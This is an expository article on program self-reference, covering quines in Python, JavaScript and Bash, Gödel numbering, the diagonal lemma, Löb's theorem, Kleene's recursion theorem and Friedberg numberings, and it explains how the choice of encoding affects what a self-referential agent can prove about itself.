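# How the encoding of a program shapes what a self-referential agent can prove about itself

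## How can a program or a sentence refer to itself?

A program refers to itself when it works on its own code, and a sentence of a formal theory refers to itself when it is about that same sentence. Neither needs a word like "this" to do so. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 rely on self-reference. Because programs handle strings and numbers, and the sentences of arithmetic are only about numbers, self-reference requires an encoding, which is a rule that represents programs, formulas or proofs as data.

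The same holds for an agent, meaning a program that acts on what it can compute or prove about programs, including itself. Its designer can choose from infinitely many encodings, and introductions to logic tend to treat the choice as a formality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes the numbers assigned to symbols as arbitrary, provided that they stay fixed. Grabmayr and Visser's *Self-Reference Upfront* (2020), however, concludes that whether arithmetic can express true self-reference "is more sensitive to the underlying coding apparatus than usually believed". Some results hold under every reasonable encoding and others do not, depending on how their constructions work.

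### Using code and mentioning it

The sentence *Ice is frozen water* uses the word "ice" to talk about a substance. The sentence *"Ice" has three letters* mentions the word itself, as the quotation marks show. Loyola Marymount University's *Use and Mention* gives a Python example of the same contrast. `print(3 + 4)` outputs 7, while `print("3 + 4")` outputs the five characters `3 + 4`, because the quotation marks turn the instruction to add into data.

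An English sentence can also refer to itself through quotation, without the word "this". Let the quine of a phrase be the phrase followed by its own quotation. An example is the sentence: Alice is reading the quine of "Alice is reading the quine of". Alice is reading the quoted phrase followed by its quotation, which is the whole sentence. The sentence contains instructions for constructing itself, since it could not contain a complete copy of itself.

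### A quine, line by line

A quine is a program that outputs its own source code without reading it from outside. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the logician W. V. O. Quine. The obvious approach, a single print statement with the program's text between quotation marks, fails because that text would have to include the print statement, quotation marks and all, and so would have to be longer than itself. A two-line Python program avoids the regress. It follows an example by Nate Soares in Arbital's *Quine*, with shorter names:

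```
t = 't = {gap}\nprint(t.format(gap=repr(t)))'
print(t.format(gap=repr(t)))
```

The first line stores a string, the template, under the name `t`. The template matches the text of the whole program, except that it has the placeholder `{gap}` where the program has the template itself. In Python, `\n` stands for a line break.

Python evaluates the second line from the inside out. First, `repr(t)` returns the string's text in quotation marks, with the line break written as `\n` again. Then `format` puts this quoted text into the gap in the template. The result is `t = ` followed by the quoted template and then the print line, which matches the source character for character. Finally, `print` displays it.

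The program needs the quotation step to print its own source. If a programmer replaces `repr(t)` with plain `t` in both lines, the output begins `t = t = {gap}`, which doesn't match the source. The output must contain the template twice, once as ordinary text and once in quotation marks, and only `repr` produces the quoted copy.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general pattern as a data segment that holds the template and an instruction segment that fills the template with itself. The paper also finds this pattern in John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, which combines a universal constructor and a copier with a description of the whole machine. A program can use the same trick to do more than print its own source. Arbital notes that for any operation a program can perform on a string, some quining program can perform that operation on its own source.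 Kleene's recursion theorem states this precisely for all computable tasks. *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (Terwijn, 2024) surveys the theorem and its generalisations.

### Numbers in place of quotation marks

Arithmetic has no strings and no quotation marks. A Gödel numbering fills the gap by giving each formula or expression its own natural number, called its code. The method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two steps. The first assigns a number to each symbol: 1 to the symbol 0, 2 to the successor mark ′ (so that 0′ stands for one), 3 to +, 4 to ×, 5 to =, and so on through the brackets, the logical signs and the variables. The second step packs a sequence of such numbers into a single number by using them as exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1, so its code is

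2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Decoding is just as mechanical, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 stand for the symbols 0 and ′, so 18 encodes the expression 0′. Codes grow quickly with length, and the five-symbol formula 0′ = 0′ already has the code 47,643,750.

Operations on formulas now become operations on numbers. For example, one arithmetical function maps the code of a formula to the code of its negation. The relation Proof(p, x) holds exactly when p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x. A computer can decide this relation by decoding p and checking the proof line by line. The provability predicate, Prov(x), is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". No general procedure decides whether Prov(x) holds, since the search for a proof may never end.

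A code is a number, and a formula cannot contain a number, only a term that names one. Such a term is called a numeral. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2026) stresses that codes and numerals differ in type. The standard numeral for n is 0 preceded by n copies of the successor symbol S, so the numeral for 3 is SSS0, and the numeral for n has n + 1 symbols.

Efficient numerals follow binary notation instead. Grabmayr and Visser build them from 0 by two operations, which take a numeral α to S(SS0 × α) or SS(SS0 × α), that is, to 2α + 1 or 2α + 2. The efficient numeral for 5 is S(SS0 × SS(SS0 × 0)), since 2 is 2 × 0 + 2 and 5 is 2 × 2 + 1. At 16 symbols, it is longer than SSSSS0, but efficient numerals are much shorter for large numbers. Naming 2430, the code of the sentence 0 = 0, takes 2431 symbols in standard notation and at most 89 in efficient notation.

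The gap widens once we assign codes to the numerals themselves. Grabmayr and Visser consider a numbering that lists all strings over a 17-symbol alphabet, shorter strings first, and uses each string's position in the list as its code. The code of the standard numeral for n then grows exponentially in n, while the code of the efficient numeral stays below 64(n + 1)⁴⁰. This bound is loose but polynomial, which is why people who study weak theories of arithmetic or short proofs prefer efficient numerals.

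### The diagonal lemma

Write n̄ for the numeral of n, and ⌜A⌝ for the code of A or, inside a formula, for the numeral of that code. The diagonal lemma states that for every arithmetical formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is a diagonal sentence, meaning that it is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property A. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, can prove this equivalence, although weaker theories also suffice.

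The proof also needs a substitution operation on codes. Let sub(a, n) be the code of the formula that results when the numeral n̄ replaces the free variable in the formula with code a. This function is computable, so some formula Sub(a, n, y) represents it in PA. The derivation below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

1. Given A(x), form the formula B(x): there is a y such that Sub(x, x, y) and A(y). In words, the result of substituting x into the formula with code x has the property A.
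2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call it k.
3. Put the numeral for k into B. The result is the sentence B(k̄). Call it D.
4. By the definition of substitution, sub(k, k) is the code of B(k̄), which is the code of D.
5. PA can verify this calculation. It proves that, for every y, Sub(k̄, k̄, y) holds if and only if y = ⌜D⌝.
6. D is the sentence "there is a y such that Sub(k̄, k̄, y) and A(y)". By step 5, PA proves D equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

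The number k in the third step is the code of B(x), not of D. Under the usual numberings, no formula can contain the standard numeral of its own code. The substitution function gets around this, as the placeholder does in the Python program, and each part of one construction corresponds to a part of the other.

| Role | Quine | Diagonal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text with a gap | the template, with `{gap}` | the formula B(x), with free variable x |
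| Quotation of that text | `repr(t)` | the numeral k̄ |
| Filling the gap | `format` | the function sub |
| Text that results | the program's own source | the sentence D |
| What happens to the result | `print` outputs it | A applies to its code |

The quine's output is identical to its source, whereas D and A(⌜D⌝), as Higuchi points out, need not be the same string; the theory proves them equivalent. The equivalence depends on the fifth step, in which PA has to prove a fact about substitution, and that takes a proof of some length.

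Gödel's sentence comes from taking "x is not provable" as A(x). The lemma then gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA proved G, it would therefore also prove ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). But the proof of G would be a finite object with a code, and it can be checked in PA, so PA would prove Prov(⌜G⌝) too. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. If a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, is it provable? The answer isn't obvious, because the sentence would be consistent with either one. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that such a sentence is always provable. He derived this from the more general theorem that if a theory proves "if A is provable then A", it proves A.

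The theorem relies on very little about the provability predicate. Löb's paper lists five conditions, four of which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had already established for their own system. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* has three, now known as the Löb conditions. With □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝), they read:

- **L1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
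- **L2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **L3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

L1 holds because an actual proof has a code that PA can check. L2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding one line gives a proof of B, and PA can prove this. L3 is L1 formalized inside PA. PA proves that if there is a proof of A, there is also a proof that A is provable.

Now suppose that PA proves □A → A for some particular sentence A.

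1. **The diagonal step.** Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → A. It supplies a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. By L1, applied to the left-to-right half of step 1, PA proves □(B → (□B → A)).
3. By L2, used twice, PA proves □B → (□□B → □A).
4. By L3, PA proves □B → □□B.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give □B → □A.
6. The supposition was □A → A, so PA proves □B → A.
7. By the right-to-left half of step 1, PA proves B.
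8. By L1, PA proves □B.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give A.

Only the first step uses a diagonal sentence. The other steps use propositional logic and conditions L1 to L3, so the encoding can affect the argument only through the sentence B and through whether the provability predicate satisfies those conditions.

The argument resembles a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb recorded at his referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then A is true as well. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is exactly what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A may be. Löb's theorem replaces truth with provability, and the paradox disappears because PA proves □A → A only when it can already prove A. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot adopt the general principle that whatever PA proves is true. It cannot adopt the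 principle even for a single sentence unless PA already proves that sentence, in which case the principle is redundant.

The link between quines and Löb's theorem is more than an analogy. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, which identifies formal proofs with programs, a proof of Löb's theorem is a program. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper on "dependently typed quining", builds several versions of this proof in the programming language Agda.

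### Gödel's second theorem

Löb's theorem applies when A is a contradiction such as 0 = S0, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA proves no contradiction. So by Löb's theorem, if PA proves ¬□⊥, then PA proves ⊥. This means that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, states this theorem for every consistent theory that has a computably enumerable set of axioms and contains a weak arithmetic called R, and for every formula that satisfies the Löb conditions for that theory.

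The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three definitions of consistency that are equivalent in classical logic: the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation, it does not prove ⊥, or there is some sentence that it does not prove. Grabmayr rules out many attempts to make consistency easier to prove by rewording it. He compares five formal versions, some about a single sentence and some that quantify over all sentences, and shows from L1 and L2 that each provably implies ¬□(0 = S0). A theory that cannot prove ¬□(0 = S0) therefore cannot prove any of the five.

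### Four choices

More than one formula can serve as Prov, although the discussion so far has assumed only one. Writing one down requires several choices. Proof(p, x) has to describe sequences of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and applying Prov to a sentence requires a way to name that sentence's code. Grabmayr takes three sources of indeterminacy from a 2011 paper by Albert Visser: the proof system, the numbering, and the formula that represents the set of axioms. Grabmayr and Visser treat the way of naming numbers as a fourth.

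A numbering assigns a number to each expression. One numbering codes strings as products of prime powers, and another lists strings by length and uses each one's position in the list. Under some far more unusual numberings, a formula can contain the numeral of its own code. Changing the numbering changes which codes the Löb conditions concern. Grabmayr concludes that a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for one fixed numbering covers only the consistency sentences built on that numbering, which leaves open whether a consistency sentence built on another might be provable.

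The choice of numerals doesn't change the codes of a given set of formulas, but it does change how many symbols it takes to write those codes. The diagonal sentence D contains the numeral for k twice. With prime-power codes and standard numerals, D would have many millions of symbols, since even the short formula 0′ = 0′ has a code above 47 million. Efficient numerals make D short enough for a machine to store. This doesn't affect whether a proof exists, but an agent that can search only proofs up to a certain length may never reach the longer version of the proof.

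A third decision is which formula to use to describe the axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, so the proof predicate needs a formula that picks them out. Two formulas can be true of exactly the same numbers without PA being able to prove that they are. Logicians call a property of a formula or program extensional if it depends only on what the formula is true of or what the program computes, and intensional if it also depends on how the formula or program is written. The provability of a consistency sentence may be intensional. Grabmayr reports that Solomon Feferman responded in 1960 by fixing the calculus and the numbering and treating the axiom formula as part of the theory's identity, so that a new description of the same axioms makes a new theory.

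The last is the proof calculus, the set of rules that determines what counts as a proof. Two calculi can yield the same theorems from the same axioms through proofs that differ in form and length. Visser's 2011 approach made the second theorem independent of this choice while keeping the numbering and the axiom formula fixed. Grabmayr's work removes the dependence on the numbering, but only among numberings that count as acceptable. Visser (2022) instead studies counterparts of consistency statements whose definition does not mention arithmetisation, in order to eliminate it as a "hidden parameter" of the theorem.

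The proof of Löb's theorem works for any combination of numbering, numerals, description of the axioms, and calculus that supplies a diagonal sentence and preserves L1 to L3. It does not cover other combinations, and it does not bound the length of the formal proofs involved. This leaves open which results about self-referential programs and theories survive a change in any of these four choices.

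## Does every programming language let a program obtain its own code?

Choosing an encoding for programs amounts to choosing a programming language, since a language determines which strings or numbers count as programs and what each one computes. In every general-purpose language in ordinary use, a program can obtain its own code, even without a command for reading source files. This follows from Kleene's recursion theorem, which needs only mild assumptions about the language. But logicians have constructed artificial languages in which the theorem fails, even though they can compute everything computable. Comparing these with ordinary languages shows which features self-reference depends on.

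### Programming systems and the s-m-n theorem

A programming system is a computable listing of programs together with the partial function that each one computes. The functions are partial because a program may run forever on some inputs. {p}(x) denotes the output of program p on input x, and {p} denotes the whole function. Moelius (2018), in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems*, requires that a single algorithm compute {p}(x) from p and x, and that every partial computable function have at least one program in the system. The system therefore contains an interpreter for its own programs.

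Neither demand concerns how to make new programs from old ones. The s-m-n theorem does. It holds for ordinary languages and provides a computable function S, defined for all inputs, such that

{S(p, a)}(b) = {p}(a, b).

S takes a program with two inputs and a value for one of them, and returns a program with that value built in. In Python this is one line of string handling. Suppose that programs find their inputs in the variables `a` and `b`. Then S only has to put an assignment in front of the program's text:

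```
def S(p, x):
    return 'a = ' + repr(x) + '\n' + p
```

Programmers also use this operation to make software faster. A partial evaluator fixes some of a program's inputs and simplifies the resulting code. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (Kavvos, 2016) recounts how Futamura noticed that fixing the source program as an input to an interpreter produces a compiled version of that program.

A programming system is acceptable if, for every other system, some computable function translates that system's programs into its own. Hartley Rogers showed that the acceptable systems are exactly those with a function S. Suppose a system has S, and let [p](x) be the output of program p on input x in any other system. Since [p](x) is computable from p and x, the system with S has a program i such that {i}(p, x) = [p](x). This i is an interpreter for the other language, and S(i, p) is the translation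 of p. Conversely, if Python programs can be translated into a system, then that system has an S, which translates a program into Python, fixes the input with Python's S and translates the result back.

Composition could replace S as the requirement for an acceptable system. Kavvos reports that Machtey, Winklmann and Young proved that a system is acceptable exactly when a computable function turns any two programs into a program that runs one on the output of the other.

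### What Rogers's isomorphism theorem makes independent of the encoding

A translation between two acceptable systems may send several programs to the same program, and it may miss some programs in the target system. Rogers's isomorphism theorem shows that there is always a computable translation h that does neither. It pairs each program p of one system with exactly one program h(p) of the other, with none left over, and p and h(p) compute the same function, so {p} = [h(p)]. Any two acceptable systems therefore differ only by a computable renaming of programs.

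If a fact about programs is unchanged by such a renaming and holds in one acceptable system, it holds in all of them. For example, every partial computable function has infinitely many programs, and no algorithm decides whether two given programs compute the same function. Facts about particular codes do not carry over. Program 17 may halt in one system and run forever in another, and programs for the same function may differ in length and speed between systems.

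Quines fall between these cases. Both systems have them, but the renaming usually does not turn a quine in one system into a quine in the other, because being a quine depends on a program's code as well as on what it computes. If q is a quine in one system, then {q}(x) = q for every x. Its counterpart h(q) in the other system computes the same function, so it also outputs q. But its own code is h(q), so it is a quine only if h(q) = q.

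Some properties defined in terms of program codes can also be defined without them. A set of numbers is computably enumerable if a program can list its members. Such a set A is *creative* if some computable method takes the code of any computably enumerable set that shares no members with A and returns a number outside both sets. It is *complete* if a computable function can convert membership questions about any computably enumerable set into membership questions about A. Although the definition of completeness does not mention codes, Myhill used the recursion theorem in 1955 to prove that every creative set is complete, and Post had in effect shown the converse. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, considers this equivalence foundationally significant because it equates a property that depends on coding with one that does not.

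### Kleene's recursion theorem

The theorem states that for every partial computable function f(e, x) there is a program e such that {e}(x) = f(e, x) for every x. Here f is the task, and the program e performs it with its own code as the first input. The proof needs only S:

1. Let g(z, x) = f(S(z, z), x). This function is computable because f and S are.
2. It therefore has a program. Call it p.
3. Let e = S(p, p).
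4. Then {e}(x) = {p}(p, x) = g(p, x) = f(S(p, p), x) = f(e, x).

Kleene published the theorem in 1938 in a short paper, where its proof takes up the last two lines of a section. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property. According to Terwijn, Kleene first found the fixed point in the lambda calculus, a formal system of functions that apply to one another, and then translated it into computability theory.

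The construction works in Python with the function S defined above. Take the task of printing the length of one's own code. The program p consists of the last two lines below, and e = S(p, p) is the whole text:

```
a = "me = 'a = ' + repr(a) + '\\n' + a\nprint(len(me))"
me = 'a = ' + repr(a) + '\n' + a
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores the text of p. The second passes that text to S as both arguments, as the formula S(z, z) requires, so `me` holds the complete source of all three lines. The third prints 103, the number of characters in the program, including the two line breaks. To make the program do something else with its code, a programmer can change the last line and the copy of it in the first.

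Like the earlier quine, this program builds its copy while running. In *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, a set of slides for a talk, Case pictures this as a robot that sees its own mechanism in a mirror, copies it onto a writing board and computes with the copy.

Case gives two examples of what a program can do with such a copy. One program recognises exact copies of itself by outputting 1 if its input is its own code and 0 otherwise. The other accepts a finite set of inputs that is enormous compared with its own size. It uses a computable function H, which can be chosen to grow as fast as we like. The program computes its own size s in bits, then H(s), and accepts the numbers from 0 to H(s). If H grows quickly, these H(s) + 1 numbers are far too many for a program of that size to store in a table.

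Self-reproduction can also depend on the output format. A Turing machine, an abstract computer that writes symbols on a tape, might write its own code but leave other marks after it. Moschovakis removes these marks with a computable function, *tidy*, that converts any machine into one that computes the same result and leaves nothing else on the tape. By the recursion theorem, some machine z outputs the code of tidy(z). Since tidy(z) gives the same output without the extra marks, it reproduces itself exactly.

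### Three forms of the theorem

In an acceptable system, the recursion theorem holds in several easily confused forms. The literature distinguishes two of them by capital and small letters.

- **KRT**, the constructive form: a computable function h takes every program p to a program h(p) such that {h(p)}(x) = {p}(h(p), x).
- **krt**, the existence form: for every partial computable f(e, x) there is a program e such that {e}(x) = f(e, x).
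- **fprt**, Rogers's fixed-point form: for every computable function f that transforms each program into a program, there is a program e such that {e} = {f(e)}.

The proof above gives KRT because each of its steps is computable. KRT implies krt, but krt alone gives no method for finding the program. krt also implies fprt. Given a transformation f, krt guarantees a program e that, on input x, computes f(e) and runs the resulting program on x, so e and f(e) compute the same function.

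The argument from fprt back to krt requires s-m-n. Given a task f(e, x), let g(e) be a program with e built in as the first input, so that {g(e)}(x) = f(e, x). If g is computable, then by fprt some program e computes the same function as g(e), so e performs the task on its own code. A system without s-m-n may have no such computable g.

The fixed point in fprt is a program whose behaviour the transformation leaves unchanged, although its code may change. Higuchi gives the example f(n) = n + 1. No number equals its successor, but every acceptable system has two consecutive programs that compute the same function. Kavvos uses a transformation that adds 1 to even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones, which implies that some even-numbered program computes the same function as the next program. Such transformations are intensional, but fprt still applies to them.

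An effective version of fprt holds in a wider class of numberings. A numbering is precomplete if an unfinished computation of a program can itself serve as a program. More exactly, for every partial computable function ψ there is a computable function d, defined for all n, such that d(n) and ψ(n) name the same object whenever ψ(n) has a value. In an ordinary language, d(n) is the program "compute ψ(n), then run the result". Terwijn credits Yuri Ershov with the proof that the fixed-point theorem holds in every precomplete numbering. *Fixed Point Theorems for Precomplete Numberings* (Barendregt and Terwijn, 2018) also discusses the converse, that a numbering is precomplete if a single computable function finds fixed points for all partial computable transformations, wherever these give a result. So the effective version of fprt requires only the ability to postpone a computation until the program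 runs.

### A system in which self-reference fails

In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a programming system in which every partial computable function has exactly one program. Moelius calls any such system a Friedberg numbering. In such a system, fprt fails because the map from n to n + 1 is computable but has no fixed point. A fixed point would be a program e that computes the same function as program e + 1, and no two programs compute the same function. Therefore krt, KRT and s-m-n also fail, although the system can compute everything that Python can.

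An interpreter for Friedberg's programs can be written in Python, so they can be translated into Python. No algorithm can translate in the other direction. If a computable function t did this, two Python programs p and q would compute the same function exactly when t(p) and t(q) were identical. Comparing the translations would then decide whether p and q compute the same function, which no algorithm can do. Each Python program has an equivalent in Friedberg's system, but there is no general method for finding it.

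A Friedberg numbering may still contain a quine by accident. Exactly one of its programs outputs 0 on every input. If we swap that program's number with 0, the numbering still has one program per function, and program 0 outputs its own code. A single quine is therefore weak evidence that a language supports self-reference, since krt requires a suitable program for every task.

Kavvos regards all systems that are not acceptable as "somehow pathological", because a language that can compute everything computable fails to be acceptable only if it lacks an interpreter or a computable way to fix an input. That is fair for languages meant for practical use, but the artificial systems are useful because they separate properties that always occur together in real languages.

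### How much self-reference each form provides

Riccardi studied which program constructions a programming system can have while lacking others. Kavvos reports that Riccardi found systems with fixed points in Rogers's sense but not in Kleene's. In *Program Self-reference in Constructive Scott Subdomains*, Case and Moelius (2009) ask whether Rogers's theorem (fprt) or Kleene's (krt) better captures self-reference. They state that, for partial computable functions on the natural numbers, fprt is strictly weaker than krt, and only krt guarantees that quines, programs that reproduce themselves, exist. They conclude that krt is the better formalisation, since a quine surely refers to itself. They also extend krt to other domains of computation, and the two theorems are equivalent in some of these.

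The gap arises from how fprt gives a program its own code. A fixed point e of f behaves like f(e), which may have e built in. But a system without s-m-n may have no computable way to build e into a program, and then there is no suitable f to apply fprt to.

| Property of a programming system | What it provides | Does it guarantee quines? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | A computable way to fix any input of a program | Yes |
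| KRT | A computable way to find a self-referential program for any task | Yes |
| krt | A self-referential program for any task | Yes |
| fprt | A program whose behaviour survives a given transformation | No |

Each property in the table implies those below it but none of those above it. Even KRT does not make a system acceptable. James Royer proved this by comparing self-reference with other control structures, which are ways of forming a program from given programs or data. A control structure is denotational if what the combined program computes depends only on what its parts compute. If-then-else and composition are denotational. Self-reference is not, because what the combined program computes also depends on its own code.

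Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference* summarises Royer's result. Neither self-reference nor if-then-else can be built from the other alone, but together they can build every control structure, including s-m-n. So a system with KRT and a computable way to form conditionals is acceptable. The two might work together roughly as follows. A program that has its own text can use part of it as data, and conditionals provide ways to vary the text.

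Case and Moelius (2011) found that no denotational control structure complements the existence form, krt, as if-then-else complements KRT. They did find other structures that complement krt, but what these compute depends on more than what their parts compute. Some are close enough to denotational structures to count as "quasi-denotational".

No collection of recursive (computable) denotational control structures characterises exactly the systems in which krt holds, and Royer had already shown the same for KRT. A language designer therefore cannot give a checklist of ordinary constructs that is both necessary and sufficient for self-reference. By contrast, composition alone is enough to characterise the acceptable systems. In *Some Independence Results for Control Structures in Complete Numberings*, Jain and Nessel (2001) studied control structures in a setting more general than acceptable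 systems.

Although krt asserts only existence, it is also constructive under a suitable description of tasks. Suppose that krt holds in some system. Write [e](x) for the output of its program e on input x, and {p}(c, x) for the output of program p on inputs c and x in an acceptable system. Let the pair (e, p) describe the task that takes inputs c and x and computes [e](x) if c = e and {p}(c, x) otherwise. Program e performs this task on its own code, so the trivial function that takes (e, p) to e finds a self-referential program for every description.

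Every task also has a description of this kind. If {p} is the task, krt provides a program e such that [e](x) = {p}(e, x), and for this e the exception changes nothing. So whenever krt holds, some language for describing tasks makes finding self-referential programs computable. In practice this may not help, because someone who starts with a task in Python still has to find its description in that language.

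### What an agent needs for usable self-knowledge

Case and Moelius say the programs that krt provides have "usable self-knowledge", because each one makes a copy of itself and then performs a task with the copy. krt guarantees only that such a program exists, but someone building an agent has to turn a description of the agent's task into an actual program, which requires KRT. The simplest way to get KRT is for the language to have a computable S and to let programs compute S themselves. In Python, `repr` and string concatenation are enough for this. A reflection API, which hands a running program its code, would save the program from having to reconstruct it, though the computing resources needed would differ.

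An agent can obtain its code without being able to run it. The proof of the recursion theorem uses no interpreter, so it also works in some languages in which every program halts, such as one where the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. If such a language can compute S and fix inputs, it has programs that print their own source or measure their own length. But the language cannot contain its own interpreter, because the recursion theorem would then give a program that runs its own code on its input and adds 1 to the result. Since every program in the language halts, this one would have an output, and that output would have to be one greater than itself.

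These languages also reverse the relation between the two theorems. Self-referential programs exist for every task the language can express, but fprt fails for the transformation that adds 1 to a program's output. In Python, a program that never halts is a fixed point of that transformation. An agent that needs to simulate itself or others without restriction must therefore use a language in which some programs run forever.

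Two agents may each need the other's code as well as their own. Suppose the agents have codes a and b, and the first should compute f(a, b, x) and the second g(a, b, x). In an acceptable system, the recursion theorem with parameters gives a computable function that maps any b to a program a(b) that computes f(a(b), b, x) on input x. Applying the recursion theorem again, to g(a(b), b, x), gives a program b that computes the second task, and a(b) is then the code of the first agent. This can fail outside the acceptable systems, because krt for single programs does not imply its counterpart for pairs.

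Access to its own text gives a program only low-level self-knowledge. Case contrasts this with knowledge of general behaviour, such as a machine's knowledge that it computes a strictly increasing function. The text does not state such a fact, and simulation can confirm it only for finitely many inputs. Case notes that a machine could prove it in a sufficiently powerful and correct mathematical theory, provided that the machine's complete code is available in the theory. An agent that acts on what it can prove about itself therefore needs both a language that can reproduce its code and a proof system that can represent it.

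## What do quines and reflection APIs cost?

A program can rebuild its own text, as the recursion theorem guarantees, or get it from the language or its runtime system (the software that executes programs), if either provides a way. In ordinary languages, both methods use few computing resources, but they differ in how long the program has to be and in what can make its copy wrong. A program uses far more resources when it runs its copy on an interpreter written in the same language.

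### One task by three routes

Take again the task of printing the length of one's own source. The three-line Python program in the previous section, which follows the proof of the recursion theorem, does this in 103 characters. Now suppose that Python had a primitive, written `*`, whose value was the text of the running program. This would be enough:

```
print(len(*))
```

The output would be 13. Python has no such primitive, but its standard library has `inspect.getsource`, which finds the file that a piece of code came from and returns the text:

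```
import inspect, sys
print(len(inspect.getsource(sys.modules[__name__])))
```

These two lines have 72 characters, counting the line break between them. If the file ends there, the program nevertheless prints 73, because Python's file-reading code adds a line break to a last line that lacks one. JavaScript offers a similar call for functions:

```
function f() { return f.toString().length }
```

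Here `f()` returns 43, the length of the function, whatever else the program contains.

| Route | Length in characters | Steps to obtain the text | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion theorem | 103 | 5: store a string, quote it, join the parts three times | The exact text |
| Primitive `*` | 13 | 1 | The text or a parsed tree, depending on the language |
| `inspect.getsource` | 72 | 1 call, which finds and reads a file | The file's text, with a final line break |
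| `toString` | 43 | 1 call | The text of one function |

The first program contains its task twice, once as code and once inside the string, so each character added to the task adds at least two to the program, compared with one for the other programs. Building the copy takes time roughly proportional to its length. If each joining step makes a new string, Python writes 265 characters in the example to produce the 103-character copy.

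Python can avoid the duplication with `exec`, which runs a string as a program:

```
s='print(len("s=%r;exec(s)"%s))';exec(s)
```

This program prints 40, its own length. The `%r` inserts the quoted form of `s`, as `repr` did before. The task now appears only inside the string, so the program is much shorter but needs an interpreter while it runs.

### When the copy is wrong

A quine's copy of itself is correct only if whoever edits the program edits both halves. If someone adds a comment at the end of the 103-character program, it still prints 103. The primitive `*` avoids this because the interpreter supplies the text it is executing.

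A call to the runtime depends on what the runtime has kept. Python's `inspect.getsource` reads the file at the time of the call, so if someone has edited the file since the program started, it returns the new text while the old code is still running. If the file is missing, the call raises an error. The function's compiled instructions are still available through its `__code__` attribute, but without comments or layout. In JavaScript, `toString` returns the exact text of a user-written function if the runtime has kept it. For a built-in function, it returns a placeholder containing `[native code]`.

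Python can parse the text into a tree, which also drops comments and spacing. An agent doesn't need these to run or analyse its code, but if it compares its program with another, it may get a different answer from the trees than from the text.

The command language Bash has an even shorter version of the file-reading route. Caporaso and Corriero (2007), in *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash*, prove the recursion theorem for Bash scripts by giving each script its own file name. Their self-printing script, stored in a file called `kself`, has 19 characters:

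```
set kself $1;cat $1
```

The first command makes `kself` the script's first argument, and the second prints the file of that name. They call this a "rather compact quine", but it reads its source from a file, so it isn't a quine in the sense used here. If a user renames the file, the script can no longer find it. Their C version builds its source from strings inside the program.

### Self-copying without numerical codes

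A program that works on prime-power codes has to factorise large numbers to read its own symbols. Quines in Python avoid this because strings are part of the language. Python is a large language with quotation built in, but a much smaller one is enough. Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* describes a machine whose numbered registers hold strings of two characters, 1 and #, and whose programs are strings of the same characters.

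The language, 1#, has five kinds of instruction. Two add a 1 or a # to the end of a register, two jump forwards or backwards, and one removes the first character of a register and branches according to what it was. For instance, `11#` adds a 1 to register 2, and `11##` adds a # to it. A programmer can usually run one program after another by joining their texts.

Quoting a string means replacing each 1 with `1#` and each # with `1##`, which gives a program that writes the original string into register 1. Moss's program *diag* takes a string and returns its quotation followed by the string. Running *diag* on its own text produces a program called *self*, which is the quotation of *diag* followed by *diag*. When *self* runs on empty registers, the quotation writes the text of *diag* into register 1, and *diag* then replaces it with the text of *self*.

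*diag* has 176 characters: 102 1s and 74 #s. Its quotation therefore has 2 × 102 + 3 × 74 = 426 characters, and *self* has 602. Running *self* takes 3,322 steps: 176 to write *diag*, 1,058 to copy and quote it, and 2,088 to move the results back into register 1. By comparison, a prime-power code for *diag* alone would have more than 400 digits.

General-purpose self-reference takes more computation than self-copying. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) implemented 1# with a step counter and ran programs built by Moss's version of the recursion theorem. Even for a small task, the program took 20,000 to 40,000 steps to copy itself before reading its input. Kleene's construction took about twice as long.

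Much of this time goes into scanning strings one character at a time. Jones therefore also uses TINY, a language that Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum devised. TINY stores programs as trees and can put one tree inside another by storing a pointer to it, so quoting a long program takes no more steps than quoting a short one. TINY has no loops or tests, and every program in it runs in constant time, but it can still carry out Kleene's construction. The repeated parts of a self-referential program share memory, so the program becomes long only when someone prints it.

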